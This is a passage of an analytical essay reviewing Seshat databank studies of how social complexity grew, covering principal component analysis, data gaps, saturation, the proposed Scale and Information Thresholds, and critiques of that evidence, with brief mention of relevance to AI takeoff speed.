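Here Y is the society's complexity, X is a suspected cause, N is the complexity of its neighbours, and R is the complexity of societies with related languages. If c, the coefficient on X, stays clearly above zero once N and R are included, X helps predict complexity beyond what measured copying and inheritance explain.

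Shin and colleagues summarize an earlier analysis in which the best predictor of a society's information systems was the state of those systems in previous centuries. Common descent was the next best predictor, ahead of both money and population. Related societies inherit similar ways of keeping records, so any test of whether information processing drives growth has to account for shared descent.

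The corrections have limits. Bromham and Yaxley warn that adding region or latitude to a model may not solve the problem, since the observations remain dependent on one another. A term based on neighbours' actual values is better, but it can include only neighbours in the sample, and the original thirty areas were deliberately far apart. Language family is also a rough guide to borrowing. A term for it would miss what Japan took from China, because Japanese and Chinese are unrelated. Neighbours often share ancestry as well, which makes it hard to separate the influence of borrowing from that of common descent.

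Other researchers place societies on a family tree of languages and test whether two traits have changed together on many separate branches. *State formation across cultures and the role of grain* did this for 868 societies from the *Ethnographic Atlas*. For every trait it examined, related societies were more alike than chance would predict, so treating the societies as independent would have been a mistake. But only 83 of them had data on taxation. When no full tree is available, researchers can compare pairs of cultures that are each other's closest relatives in the sample, a method described in *Parasites and politics*. Each pair counts as one independent comparison, so thirty areas would yield at most fifteen comparisons.

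Turchin and colleagues also ran a test in 2018 that partly answers Galton. They left out one world region at a time and used the relationships between social features in the other nine to predict each feature in the missing region. A score of 1 meant perfect prediction, and 0 meant no better than guessing the average. The median score for North America was 0.91, although this rests on only 11 complete observations. Copying is a poor explanation for that result because North American societies had almost no contact with the Old World before 1492. Scores were much lower for Southeast Asia (0.08, with eight complete observations) and for Oceania and Australia (0.14, with one). The test supports the idea that features such as government and population go together, but it doesn't measure how quickly they changed.

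*The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* describes one study that accounted for ancestry and also bears on abruptness. Currie and colleagues studied Pacific societies and found that political complexity usually rose in small steps, while declines could be larger. Archaeological and linguistic evidence supported their reconstruction. Their finding can be consistent with the sudden rises in Seshat because "small" refers to the size of each step, and a society could have passed through each level of hierarchy in turn within a century or two.

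### What survives and what scholars study

The data are also more complete for some regions than others. In the 2018 dataset, only 203 of the 414 observations had a value for every summary measure. Of these, 157 came from Europe, Africa, Southwest Asia and East Asia, and five came from South America. Values imputed for other regions therefore rest mainly on the well-documented ones, and may make poorly documented societies look more like well-documented ones than they were.

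The best picture of how knowledge varies comes from a survey of archaeologists that the ArchaeoGLOBE Project published in 2019 as *Archaeological assessment reveals Earth’s early transformation through land use*. The project divided the inhabited world into 146 regions and asked specialists how people had used the land at ten dates between 10,000 years ago and 1850 CE. For each region they knew, the archaeologists estimated how common foraging, herding and farming had been, and rated their own expertise and the quality of the data. 255 archaeologists completed 711 questionnaires.

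Their expertise rose steadily from the earliest date, peaked at 2,000 years ago and then dropped sharply. The project attributes the drop to archaeologists relying less on plant and animal remains once they have written records and more abundant artefacts. Such a change of method can create a false break in a long series, because the numbers before and after it come from different kinds of evidence.

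Knowledge was consistently good for parts of Southwest Asia, Europe, northern China, Australia and North America. It was poor for much of Southeast Asia and for Central and West Africa, where there is less money for fieldwork and training. The organizers worked mainly in English and recruited through their own professional networks, which probably exaggerated the contrast. Coverage also depends on the question. Archaeologists know a good deal about how people used land in Australia, but Australia and Oceania together had only one complete observation in Seshat, where most variables concern government, writing and other features of states.

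The project then compared its results with HYDE, the most widely used reconstruction of past land use. Among 130 regions with substantial farmland today, the archaeologists dated the start of intensive farming earlier than HYDE did in 69 and later in 26. In 27 regions, their date was earlier by more than a thousand years. KK10, a less widely used reconstruction, generally gave earlier dates than the archaeologists did. So thin evidence does not always produce late dates, but when it does, it makes history look more abrupt. If the end of a transition is well dated but its start is placed a thousand years too late, the transition appears to have taken a thousand years less than it did.

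The archaeologists describe a gradual decline in foraging. It was no longer widespread in 40 percent of regions by 8,000 years ago, 63 percent by 3,000 years ago and 73 percent by 1850. But these are worldwide totals, so they smooth out rapid changes in individual regions, as averages across Seshat's areas do.

As with moralizing gods, writing can distort the record, because Seshat both measures it and relies on it as evidence for other measures. Ruins can show that a town had a wall or a granary, but scholars usually need texts to identify full-time judges or an examination system for officials. When a society starts to write on durable material, evidence for many institutions can appear at once, even if some are centuries old, so its complexity seems to jump just as writing arrives. This makes history look more abrupt than it was and biases the evidence towards the theory that better information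 processing sets off growth.

Medium-sized societies may also be missing from the data because archaeologists have excavated or published fewer of them. Shin and colleagues checked whether this could explain why polities fall into two clusters, one of simpler societies and one of more complex ones. The clusters remained after several adjustments, but the researchers conceded that these tests might not rule out that explanation.

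### The missing industrial revolution

The industrial era is the most important omission for the study of AI takeoff. Seshat's coders started each area's series just before the industrial revolution, usually at 1800 or 1900 depending on the place, and worked backwards. The main dataset therefore stops before the best-documented acceleration in history.

The sample in the 2018 study ends by 1900, so it leaves out the clearest candidate for a rapid worldwide transition. This omission makes the long-run record look smoother, and it makes earlier jumps look more important because there is no modern change to compare them with. The study's complexity score runs from 0 to 10, but 10 is only the highest value in that sample.

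As a result, Seshat can't show whether industrialization was faster than the rise of early states, or whether a particular kind of change usually comes before an industrial revolution. A researcher could append modern statistics to Seshat's series, but the different units and methods would make it hard to tell a real acceleration from a break where the two sources meet.

Newer releases have widened Seshat's geographical coverage more than they have extended it in time. The 2020 release said the project would eventually cover all past societies up to the present. *The Polaris2025 Seshat Data Release*, by François, Chalstrey and colleagues, presents a dataset that replaces that release as the most complete public version. The main changes it lists to the databank itself are new database software, community tools and a mapping portal, not a later end date. Seshat's *Data* page offers a newer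 snapshot, Polaris-2026, described as the basis for the team's next series of papers.

A newer collection on transfers of power has entries from the 1850s and 1860s, including one for Futa Jallon, a West African state that had not industrialized. It records who succeeded whom and whether there was a revolt or an invasion, but like the Cliopatria maps, it doesn't measure complexity.

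## The single score for social complexity

Turchin and colleagues calculated a single score for every polity from 51 coded variables, and the jumps they reported in 2018 are jumps in that score. How abrupt a region's history looks therefore depends partly on how they built the score.

### From 51 variables to nine characteristics

The team first combined the variables into nine summary measures, called complexity characteristics. Three measure size: the polity's population, its territory and the population of its largest settlement. A fourth averages the number of levels in the polity's administrative, religious and military hierarchies and in its ranking of settlements from village to capital. The other five cover government, infrastructure, writing, money and kinds of text.

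*Fitting Dynamic Regression Models to Seshat Data* (Turchin 2018) gives the rules for scoring government, infrastructure, writing, texts and money. Government is a count of 11 features, such as full-time judges and an examination system for officials, and infrastructure is a count of 12, such as roads and ports. Writing runs from 0 to 4. A polity gets 1 for memory aids such as tallies, 2 for fuller records without a script, such as the knotted cords of the Andes, 3 for short inscriptions and 4 for texts of several sentences or more. It also gets one point for each of nine kinds of text, including calendars, histories and fiction, if clear evidence of that kind of text survives. Money runs from 0 for none to 6 for paper currency.

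The three sizes vary too widely to use directly, since a polity could have a few hundred people or a hundred million. The team takes their base-10 logarithms, so each tenfold increase in size adds 1 to the value.

These steps are conventions, because no natural measure makes going from tallies to knotted cords as large an advance as going from inscriptions to long texts. Turchin presents the information scale as one possible scheme and leaves other researchers free to combine the variables differently.

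### How nine measures become one

Principal component analysis summarizes several related variables as a weighted sum, with weights chosen to capture as much of their joint variation as possible. The table shows a simple example with two variables and four imaginary societies. To make the variables comparable, a researcher subtracts each variable's average from its values and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. The first principal component, PC1, is then the sum of the two standardized values divided by √2.

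| Society | Population | Kinds of text | Population (logged, standardized) | Texts (standardized) | PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 2 | −1.26 | −0.63 | −1.34 |
| B | 10,000 | 0 | −0.63 | −1.26 | −1.34 |
| C | 1 million | 8 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 1.34 |
| D | 10 million | 6 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 1.34 |

The correlation between the two variables, r, is 0.8. Each standardized variable has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 2. PC1 has a variance of 1 + r, or 1.8, so it captures 90 percent of the total. The single score treats A and B as equal, and C and D as equal, because the differences within each pair lie entirely in the remaining 10 percent.

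A high percentage means little without a baseline. PC1 would explain 50 percent of the variance in two unrelated variables and about 11 percent in nine. If all nine had the same correlation r with one another, the share would be (1 + 8r) / 9.

Turchin and colleagues found that PC1 captured 77.2 percent of the variation in their 414 observations, which by this formula corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.74 between two characteristics. The actual correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.88. When Shin and colleagues repeated the calculation, each characteristic's correlation with PC1, known as its loading, fell between 0.80 (money) and 0.93 (population), so no characteristic dominated the score.

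The team had expected two separate dimensions rather than one, the first for size and hierarchy and the second for features such as government and writing. According to Scheidel, Turchin's 2025 book reports a similar result in a larger sample of 536 polities, where PC1 captures 79 percent of the variation. This suggests that the result does not depend on the original choice of 30 areas, though it isn't independent confirmation because the polities come from the same database.

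### Traits that occur together

The percentage describes how traits occur together, not how fast they changed. Shin and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose someone shuffled the dates of all the observations, so that imperial Rome might be dated to 3000 BCE and a Neolithic village to 1500 CE. Every polity would keep its score, and PC1 would still capture 77 percent of the variation, because the calculation doesn't use dates. Similarly, if societies A to D had followed one another in a single valley, the table would be the same whether the change from B to C took a century or three thousand years.

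To study speed, researchers have to plot the scores against time, which is how Turchin and colleagues found the jumps. A flat stretch between jumps means only that the team had no evidence of change. The dataset Turchin used for *Fitting Dynamic Regression Models* covered 32 areas, and about half of its 902 century-by-century observations repeat the previous century's values. Iron Age Latium, for example, has one set of values for 1000 to 717 BCE, which appear three times in the dataset. Conditions there may have been stable, but gradual change that nobody can date would produce the same repeated values.

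The percentage also depends on which traits the team included. Shin and colleagues note that researchers would expect the nine characteristics to increase together. Turchin and colleagues accept that societies can be complex in other ways, and give the example of the Aranda of Australia, whose kinship system has intricate rules about who may marry whom. They argue that if they had favoured the institutions of particular cultures, the correlations would have been weaker and varied between regions. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of Western bias, but it doesn't address the possibility that they left out traits, such as elaborate kinship, that don't rise with the size of the state.

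Tosh and colleagues published a critique that proposed adding population density. In *Reply to Tosh et al*, Currie and Turchin answered that density is hard to interpret in large states where people cluster in cities, and that a small, simple society could be very dense if it had rich resources. The critics also cited an earlier study by Garry Chick that found a second dimension. The reply points out that Chick's sample consisted largely of small societies and that the second dimension mainly separated farmers from foragers.

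The logarithm of density is the logarithm of population minus that of territory, so adding density would provide no new information. But it would give more weight to cases where population and territory diverge, and would probably lower PC1's share of the variance. The disagreement is about what should count as complexity, which principal component analysis cannot settle.

Other critics have objected to the work's ambition. The statistician Andrew Gelman thought the analysis worth trying, but complained in *Can't keep up with the flood of gobbledygook* (2017) that the "tabloid model" of scientific publishing rewards big claims. Some historians reject such comparisons altogether. The team replies that unique societies can still share features, and the correlations support this. As Scheidel remarks, under current orthodoxy in the humanities, a result like the 79 percent should not be possible.

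### Logarithms and ceilings

The logarithmic scales also make recent growth look smaller than it is in absolute terms. A state that grows from 10 million people to 100 million adds 90 million, but it moves up the population scale by the same single step as a chiefdom that grows from 1,000 to 10,000. Acceleration in the sense that matters for takeoff speed is still visible, because steady percentage growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale and a rising percentage rate bends the line upwards.

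A variable at the top of its scale cannot record further change, a problem called saturation. Turchin adds the writing and text scores to make an information score with a maximum of 13. Societies tend to reach that maximum by the Middle Ages. The Roman Empire had reached it under its early emperors, so the printing press or the telegraph could not have raised its score. Turchin acknowledges that measuring modern societies would require more variables, for example to cover computers.

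Five of the nine characteristics have fixed ceilings: government, infrastructure, writing, texts and money. Suppose all nine rise by one standard deviation in one period, which brings these five to their ceilings. If the other four rise by another standard deviation in the next period, the overall score rises by less than half as much as before. The plot then shows a burst followed by a levelling-off, even though size and hierarchy are still growing as fast as before.

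Yes-or-no codes can also exaggerate the burst. Courts might spread through a kingdom over three centuries, but their code changes from absent to present at a single date. The score is therefore a poor guide to how quickly institutions developed. For the most advanced societies, it also contains almost no information about improvements in record-keeping after antiquity.

### The gap between simple and complex societies

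The distribution of observations along PC1 has two peaks. On the original scale, where the average is 0, one peak is near −4 and consists mostly of small polities, while the other is near 2 and consists of larger ones. Few polities fall in between. Turchin and colleagues saw this as some initial support for the idea that societies evolve towards certain types and move quickly from one to another.

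The 77 percent figure is harder to interpret because the data form two clusters, while its strict interpretation assumes a single bell-shaped cloud. In the table of imaginary societies, the more populous society in both the small pair and the large pair has fewer kinds of text than the other. The strong positive correlation comes entirely from the gap between the small pair and the large pair.

The real data are less extreme. When Shin and colleagues fitted the clusters separately, the main component captured roughly 54 to 58 percent of the variation in one and 40 to 52 percent in the other. The characteristics do go together within each cluster, but much less tightly than the headline figure suggests.

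The researchers tested whether the gap reflected a real division between types of society. They divided PC1 into ten intervals and counted how often regions moved from each interval to every other over 500 years. They then simulated each region, starting from the date and score at which it enters Seshat and moving it at random according to those frequencies, which stayed the same throughout history. The simulation produced two clusters much like the real ones, although it did not assume two stable types of society.

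Much of the lower cluster seems to come from how regions enter the record. Most enter with low scores, but at dates thousands of years apart. Each of these regions adds observations at the bottom of the scale, while those with short records may add none higher up. In simulations where regions were equally likely to start anywhere on the scale, the lower cluster was considerably smaller.

One weakness of this test is that the frequencies came from the real data, so they would include any tendency to cross the middle quickly. The researchers therefore ran versions in which the average speed, the variability of speed, or both were equal everywhere on the scale. Two clusters still appeared, so differences in speed cannot be the only explanation, though they may contribute.

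When regions vary in speed, observations can pile up in one part of the scale even if the average speed there is no lower, because slower regions contribute more observations. With one observation per century, if every region crosses that part in four centuries, each contributes about four observations. If half the regions instead move at half that speed and the rest at one and a half times that speed, the average speed is the same, but the crossing takes 5.3 centuries on average, so there are more observations per region.

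The upper cluster is harder to explain. Shin and colleagues could not rule out that complex societies tend to settle at that level. They also simulated saturation with two variables that level off at different times, and found that observations piled up at the very top of the scale, whereas the real upper peak lies below it. This is weak evidence against saturation, because the real score includes population and territory, which have no ceiling and could spread saturated polities over a range of scores. The researchers accept that saturation may add to the upper cluster. The gap could also result from the shortage of data on medium-sized societies.

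The gap is therefore poor evidence for a sudden transition, since differences in starting dates and levels could produce much of it. But the test doesn't show that change was gradual. The researchers also saw regions move quickly from the lower cluster to the upper one, and their model had too little data and too long a time step (500 years) to measure how quickly.

### What came before growth

Polity size shows how abrupt a change was better than the combined score does, because size has no upper limit. In their 2022 study, Turchin and colleagues averaged the sizes of the three largest polities in Seshat at each century mark, using a measure that combined population, territory and largest settlement. The average rose during the third millennium BCE, stagnated during the second, rose rapidly during the first and then fluctuated for about 1,500 years. This looks like a series of steps, but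 each rise lasted for centuries and the pattern depends on a handful of empires.

To find out what drove such growth, the team tested 17 possible causes, including farm yields, infrastructure, trade, class divisions, religion and warfare. Instead of PC1, they predicted size, hierarchy and the specialization of government separately, each one century ahead. They compared more than 100,000 combinations of causes using the Akaike information criterion:

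AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of coefficients in the model and L is the likelihood of the data under it. A lower value is better, so an extra cause has to improve the fit enough to justify its inclusion.

The joint spread of iron and cavalry was the strongest predictor of all three outcomes. Farm yields also had a statistically clear effect on all three. The time since farming began and a broader measure of military technology each had a clear effect on two. For size, the fitted equation was:

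Scale(t+1) = −0.24 + 1.2 Scale(t) − 0.04 Scale(t)² + 0.10 Agri + 0.00002 AgriLag + 0.16 IronCav + error

A scale value of 6 corresponds to a polity of about a million people, and 7 to one of ten million. Agri is the farm yield in tonnes per hectare, and AgriLag is the number of years since farming became common. When both iron and cavalry arrive, IronCav goes from 0 to 2, which adds 0.32 to the scale a century later, roughly doubling the population. The negative squared term slows growth as polities get larger, so the model predicts a rise to a new plateau.

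Large states and empires took longer to appear after farming and cavalry than the word "revolution" suggests. In the main regions of Eurasia, empires of more than 3 million square kilometres appeared three or four centuries after cavalry. Large states most often appeared about two thousand years after farming. In 23 percent of the regions where farming was common by 500 BCE, no large state had formed by 1500 CE.

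These results count against theories that better information processing sets off growth. The information score appeared in the best models for two of the three outcomes, but neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. Models that combined agriculture with infrastructure, trade, information and similar factors, but left out warfare, had AIC values 23 to 63 points worse than the best models. The team considers a model more than 10 points worse than the best one to have essentially no support.

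The test is less decisive about information than those numbers suggest. Once literate empires reach the maximum information score, the score can't predict which of them will keep growing. The regressions also estimated an average effect across all societies, so they could miss an effect that occurs only at a particular stage of development.

Coming first also doesn't prove that something is a cause. Turchin gives the example of a rooster, whose crowing does not make the sun rise, and warns that a variable may seem to have effects that really come from another variable the researchers left out. Iron and cavalry spread across much of Eurasia in the first millennium BCE, so the effects of any unmeasured change that spread with them could be mistaken for theirs. The team's best reply is that stateless people on the steppe invented mounted warfare, so large states cannot have been the reason it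 appeared. This rules out one kind of reverse causation, but some other factor could still have caused both the later spread of cavalry and the growth of large states.

Turchin (2025), in *The Great Holocene Transformation*, calls warfare the most important driver. He concedes that the underlying theory, in which competition between societies favours those that cooperate better, is still controversial. Scheidel considers the Inca Empire a difficult case. The team had noted that the Incas had llamas to carry supplies, but Scheidel argues that this does little to explain such a large and diverse empire.

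According to Complexity Science Hub's *The Seshat project helps to single out those theories on socio-political evolution*, competition favoured societies that could store more information and communicate over greater distances. In the team's theory, record-keeping helped states survive and hold together, but war pressured them to grow.

*Rise of the war machines*, another analysis of Seshat data, found that military technology advanced with world population, connections between regions, and the arrival of iron-working and horse riding, while a state's own size and quality of government played no major role. The spread of new techniques between societies may therefore have mattered more than the records any one state kept, which are all that Seshat's information score measures.

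## The proposed information-processing threshold

The 2022 regressions could have missed an effect of record-keeping that appears only at one stage of growth. Shin and colleagues proposed such a stage in 2020. They argue that small polities mainly grow in size until they reach a Scale Threshold, after which writing, money and texts improve faster relative to size. After a later point, the Information Threshold, polities again grow mainly in size. This proposal is the closest Seshat research comes to the claim that better information processing sets off growth.

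*Social Scale and Collective Computation* (Kohler, Bird and Wolpert, 2022), a follow-up that shares two authors with the original paper, explains why size and record-keeping might limit each other. Written records are expensive because they require scribes and eventually schools and archives, and a small society can manage without them. Iceland had no written laws when its law-speaker decreed in 1000 CE that everyone would be baptised, and its laws stayed unwritten for another century. In a large state, messages pass through many people and errors build up. Thucydides describes an Athenian commander in Sicily who sent a letter home because he didn't trust messengers to repeat his report accurately. The anthropologist Gregory Johnson had argued in the 1970s and 1980s that growing groups make worse decisions as their members' communication load rises, a problem he called scalar stress.

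### What the second component measures

Shin's team kept the single complexity score, PC1, and added the second principal component, PC2, which Turchin and colleagues had not pursued. PC2 is the weighted sum that captures the most variation left over after PC1, and it has no overall correlation with PC1. It accounts for 6.0 percent of the variation in the data, compared with 77.2 percent for PC1.

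All nine complexity characteristics raise PC1, but some raise PC2 and others lower it. PC2 is positively correlated with writing (0.31), money (0.28) and texts (0.24), and negatively with territory (−0.35), the population of the largest settlement (−0.27) and total population (−0.25). The other three characteristics are more weakly correlated with it. The table uses these published figures to calculate how far a polity would move if some of its characteristics rose by one standard deviation each.

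| Characteristics that rise | Change in PC1 | Change in PC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Territory, population and largest settlement | +1.0 | −1.2 |
| Writing, texts and money | +1.0 | +1.1 |
| All nine | +3.0 | About 0 |

PC2 therefore measures how developed a polity's records and money are for its size. It can fall even when people are writing more than ever, if the state is growing faster.

To show that a component with so little of the variation can still matter, Shin and colleagues plotted points from the equations x = t and y = sin(2t), with t running from −7 to 7. The points form a long, shallow wave. PC1 runs along the length of the wave and captures 98 percent of the variation, leaving 2 percent for the ups and downs. Yet x determines y exactly. The correlation between them is close to zero because the rises and falls cancel out, so a summary of the whole dataset hides the relationship. Turchin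 had similarly warned years earlier, in work with Andrey Korotayev on population density and warfare, that correlations can mislead when two quantities drive each other with a delay, as predators and prey do.

The example shows only that a small component can contain a pattern. Its wave has no noise, whereas polities with the same PC1 score differ a good deal on PC2.

### A fall, a rise and another fall

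The researchers sorted the 414 observations by PC1 and averaged PC2 within a window one unit wide, moved half a unit at a time. The average falls until PC1 reaches about −2.5, rises until about −0.5 and then falls again. They named the two turning points the Scale Threshold and the Information Threshold.

Kohler and colleagues later worked out how large the polities near each turning point were, using Seshat's figures.

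| | Scale Threshold | Information Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 score | About −2.5 | About −0.5 |
| Population, median | 22,750 | 87,000 |
| Population, mean | 48,000 | 300,000 |
| Largest settlement, median | 5,400 | 7,000 |
| Largest settlement, mean | 9,400 | 14,000 |
| Examples | Paris Basin, 600 BCE; Iceland, 1000 CE; Hawai‘i, 1700 CE | Middle Yellow River, 3000 BCE; Latium, 700 BCE; coastal Yemen, 1700 CE |

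Polities kept growing between the thresholds. The median population at the second threshold is nearly four times that at the first, although the median size of the largest settlement is only about 30 percent higher. "Information-dominated" growth means that records and money improved more than usual for each step up in PC1, while size continued to increase.

PC1 combines all nine characteristics, so a polity can reach the Information Threshold of −0.5 by different routes, and the threshold does not correspond to a particular invention. The area near the middle Yellow River reached it in 3000 BCE, when the nearest thing to writing there was marks on pots that may have identified the owner or maker. Coastal Yemen reached the same score in 1700 CE, in a region that had been literate for more than two thousand years. The original paper also lists Upper Egypt around 2100 BCE, after the Old Kingdom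 had collapsed, so a society may also come near the threshold when its score is falling.

### Kansai and Cuzco

Shin and colleagues use the Kansai region of Japan as an example of a society passing the Information Threshold. Its PC1 score was −0.57 in 400 CE, just short of the threshold, then 0.20 in 500 and 1.64 in 600. They draw on the archaeologist Koji Mizoguchi, who describes the region's rulers around 400 as extending their interests into Korea and trying to make communication more formal. By 500, the elite was preparing to register commoners and control them directly. The dominant clan greatly expanded its territory during the fifth and sixth centuries, and the researchers presume that the administrative advances helped.

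The case fits the model but can't show that gains in information processing came before the expansion. The administrative changes and the expansion happened in the same two centuries, and the series has only three observations for the whole period. In their account, the Chinese-style script and fiscal policies appear between 500 and 600, after Kansai had crossed the threshold.

Cuzco, the Inca capital, is the hardest case for the model. In 1500 CE its PC1 score of 0.02 put it past the Information Threshold, but its PC2 score was −2.26, about three standard deviations below average. The Incas had built an enormous state with none of the coinage and hardly any of the writing that raise a state's score in Seshat. They built it shortly before the Spanish arrived, so one of the fastest expansions in the sample happened with some of the lowest information scores for a state of that size.

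Steven Wernke, an archaeologist whose study Kohler and colleagues summarize, thinks the scoring is at fault. Seshat's scale treats a record as advanced when its signs stand for the sounds of speech. The khipu, the knotted cords on which the Incas recorded information, probably worked differently. Wernke argues that the khipu and other Inca systems were effective substitutes for Old World methods, and that the structure of the Inca economy made currency unnecessary. This is a serious objection to the codes, but raising the Inca score because the Inca state was large would assume what the model is supposed to prove. A fair revision would need separate evidence of how much the cords could record, and would have to apply equally to the Wari, an earlier Andean state that used simpler khipu.

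In the rest of the Americas, cause and effect are hard to separate. Cahokia, near modern St Louis, peaked at −2.57 in 1200 CE, just short of the Scale Threshold. Shin and colleagues suggest that few American societies became large enough to need writing, perhaps because they lacked animals that could carry people or heavy loads. Llamas could carry goods, though not warriors, which might explain why Cuzco was the exception. They also suggest that poor information processing may have kept American societies small. Both explanations could hold at different stages, but a graph of size against information processing cannot show which was the constraint in any given place. The sample also leaves out the Maya and the Aztecs, the cases that would best test these explanations.

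### How strong the pattern is

The method of finding the thresholds is a bigger problem than PC2's small share of the variation, which the sine wave shows is not a decisive objection. Shin and colleagues say their main results come from visual analysis of the graphs. They do not report a formal test of whether two sharp bends fit the averages better than a smooth curve, or of how precisely the bends can be located from the data.

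The data are also thinnest in the gap between the simpler and more complex polities, the range that matters most to the argument. Several windows there contain only 20 to 22 observations, compared with 104 in the fullest window. Each observation falls into two overlapping windows, which makes the line look smoother. The error bars show the ordinary standard error of each average, which assumes independent observations. Many observations come from successive centuries in one region, so the true uncertainty is larger than the bars suggest.

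Kohler and colleagues acknowledge two further weaknesses: a window moved along PC2 instead of PC1 would produce a different graph, and the part of the curve before the Scale Threshold depends heavily on when each region enters Seshat and how complex it already was by then. *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution* (2022) adds that the sample consists largely of relatively complex, settled societies. The initial phase of growth in size therefore describes how villages and chiefdoms differ more than how foragers became villagers.

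A reviewer suggested that a few unusual cases might have produced the pattern, such as large American societies without writing or small societies that had borrowed it, so the researchers plotted each region's path through time. Nearly every Old World region moved upward on PC2 between the thresholds. Most American regions did not, so including them weakens the average pattern. The regional paths are the best evidence in the paper because they show the same movement in many separate histories, although borrowing reduces the number of independent cases.

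Even if the bends are real, they don't show that better records allowed states to grow. Suppose a society's size score rises by 1 every century for nine centuries, regardless of its information score. Its information score stays at 0 for three centuries, rises by 2 a century for the next three, and then stays at 6. Information minus size, a rough stand-in for PC2, falls from 0 to −3, returns to 0, and falls to −3 again. This is the same zigzag, even though size grew steadily and information had no effect on it.

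Something like this could happen in Seshat because its scales for writing, texts and money have both a floor, where villages without writing start, and a ceiling. Shin's team concede that complex societies may look similar at the upper end simply because of saturation. But saturation cannot fully explain the turn at −0.5, because polities such as the one on the Yellow River were far below the top of the information scale. It more convincingly explains the later part of the decline, where literate empires are common.

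The paper's two reviewers recommended acceptance with minor changes. Peter Peregrine considered the data robust but thought the long analysis of the two clusters of polities was unnecessary. The researchers kept it, partly because the clusters had made them doubt the earlier team's decision to set PC2 aside. They removed a passage on moralizing gods that Peregrine found distracting. Neither reviewer asked for a statistical test of the thresholds in their published comments.

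The other reviewer wondered whether the process was cyclical, with the second period of growth in size leading to a second improvement in information processing. The reviewer suggested the industrial revolution as an ideal test. The researchers replied that the process could not continue within Seshat's existing codes, even if it did in reality. They declined to speculate about later periods, so they do not extend the pattern to steam power or computers.

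### Direction and speed

The word "threshold" suggests a sudden change, but here it refers to a change in what grows fastest. Wolpert, Price and colleagues (2021), in *The Past as a Stochastic Process*, set out the difference mathematically. They treat a society as a point that moves through a space of social characteristics, partly at random. In simplified form, its movement over a short time is:

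change in x = v(x) × time + random change

Here x is the society's position on PC1 and PC2, and v(x) is the average velocity of societies at that position. A society can make an abrupt leap from one position to a distant one, or it can cross a point where v changes direction, after which it tends to develop differently. Wolpert and colleagues interpret both thresholds as changes of direction, which can happen even when a society is moving very slowly.

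Neither PC1 nor the graph that defines the thresholds includes dates. The two papers on the thresholds place the Paris Basin near the Scale Threshold in both 600 BCE and 400 BCE, so it made little progress on PC1 in two centuries. Kansai gained 2.2 points in the same length of time, more than the distance between the thresholds.

Shin and colleagues also describe the thresholds as "elastic and porous frontiers", and they do not claim that societies must meet some requirement before crossing one. Later descriptions are more dramatic. Santa Fe Institute's *Research brief* (2022) on the follow-up refers to "revolutions in collective computation". Wolpert and colleagues also treat the first turning point as a marker for a "jump in social complexity" when they compare its date with the arrival of moralizing gods, although the date when a region passed −2.5 does not show that its complexity jumped.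 They find little sign that either event depended on the other.

They argue that no outside event could have caused the thresholds, since societies reached them at very different times and in distant places. This rules out a single worldwide shock, such as a change in climate, but not a technique that spread slowly from region to region, as iron and cavalry did, because that would also have reached societies at different times.

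In the same paper, the researchers used the dates in Seshat to estimate v across the whole space. They drew it as a field of arrows, whose lengths show how fast societies typically moved at each point. They present this as an illustration and don't use it to test whether growth accelerated at the Information Threshold. That is the relevant test for takeoff speed, because a society might overcome a limit on its growth and still take centuries to grow further.

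### Cases from outside the sample

Kohler and colleagues call the thresholds model tentative and describe it as a device for framing questions. They ask whether it reflects a general law or just what happened in 30 regions, only six of them in the Americas. To find out, they invited specialists to compare it with other societies. They conclude that the four regional studies fit the model "more or less well", though the details of the studies support it less than that summary suggests.

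The Tripolye mega-sites, in present-day Ukraine and Moldova, housed up to about 15,000 people each between 4100 and 3600 BCE. Their populations were below the usual range for the Scale Threshold, but the settlements were larger than is typical there, and their inhabitants had neither writing nor money. Johannes Müller and co-authors found up to five levels of social organization, which would have helped people share information and make decisions. Before the sites collapsed, the different elements of their complexity seem to have become mismatched. The 2020 paper similarly suggests that societies may fail when their size outgrows their ability to process information. Kohler's team cite the sites' short duration as possible support for this idea, although five centuries is a fairly long time.

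In Mesoamerica, Gary Feinman and David Carballo compared 30 premodern cases using a ten-point index of writing. They found only a weak link between writing and size, which depended mainly on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. They contrast Teotihuacan, which had a more collective government, with the more autocratic Maya states, and argue that the form of government influenced writing as much as size did. In *Clarifying the complexities of communication across millennia in Mesoamerica* (2022), a news report on the study, the researchers say that they found some support for a stepwise model but that size alone does not determine how people communicate. They identify four periods of marked growth, each of which followed or roughly coincided with new technologies or settings for communication. If growth only coincided with these changes, the evidence can't show that communication led to it.

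The Maya are also a counterexample to one of the stronger claims in the 2020 paper. Shin and colleagues found no small societies with sophisticated information processing in their sample, and took this to suggest that such societies were impossible. Maya states were small and had an elaborate script. Classical Athens, which Ian Morris examined for the follow-up, was another small and highly literate state. Morris found that the Greek states that grew most were not those that produced the greatest intellectual innovations, and argued that Athens owed its creativity partly to the dense network of states around it.

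Kohler's team reply that the relevant population may be the whole network of interacting states, which is plausible because merchants and scribes cross borders. But if researchers can count a single state in one case and a whole network in another, and can also question the information codes when a large state scores poorly, few histories would clearly contradict the model. Researchers also lack an independent standard for a good fit, because they cannot calculate a PC1 score for a new case without coding every variable as Seshat does. The typical population figures are a poor substitute, and those for the largest settlement even overlap between the two thresholds.

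Laura Ellyson used the original data to predict statistically the number of levels in a polity's hierarchy, separately for each of the three stretches of PC1. Her results clearly support the model only before the Scale Threshold, where territory and the size of the largest settlement were both important, as the model implies. Between the thresholds, population and the variety of texts were both significant predictors. After the Information Threshold, two measures of size mattered, but so did government and infrastructure.

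Some of the case studies suggest a different model, in which a society's growth is almost always close to the limit of what its methods of communication can support. Societies would then make many small adjustments rather than cross a single decisive threshold. Kohler and colleagues propose a test of either model. If information limits growth, the growth rate of polities should fall before each major improvement in information processing and rise immediately afterwards. They knew of no one who had tried this test. With one observation per century, it would be feasible only where the slowdown and the recovery each lasted several centuries.

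The 2022 regressions are a partial substitute. They showed no clear effect of information on later size. In another regression, summarized in the supplement to the 2020 paper, larger populations predicted better information systems a century later. Together, these results are stronger evidence that size creates a need for records than that records then allow further growth.

### Societies as computers

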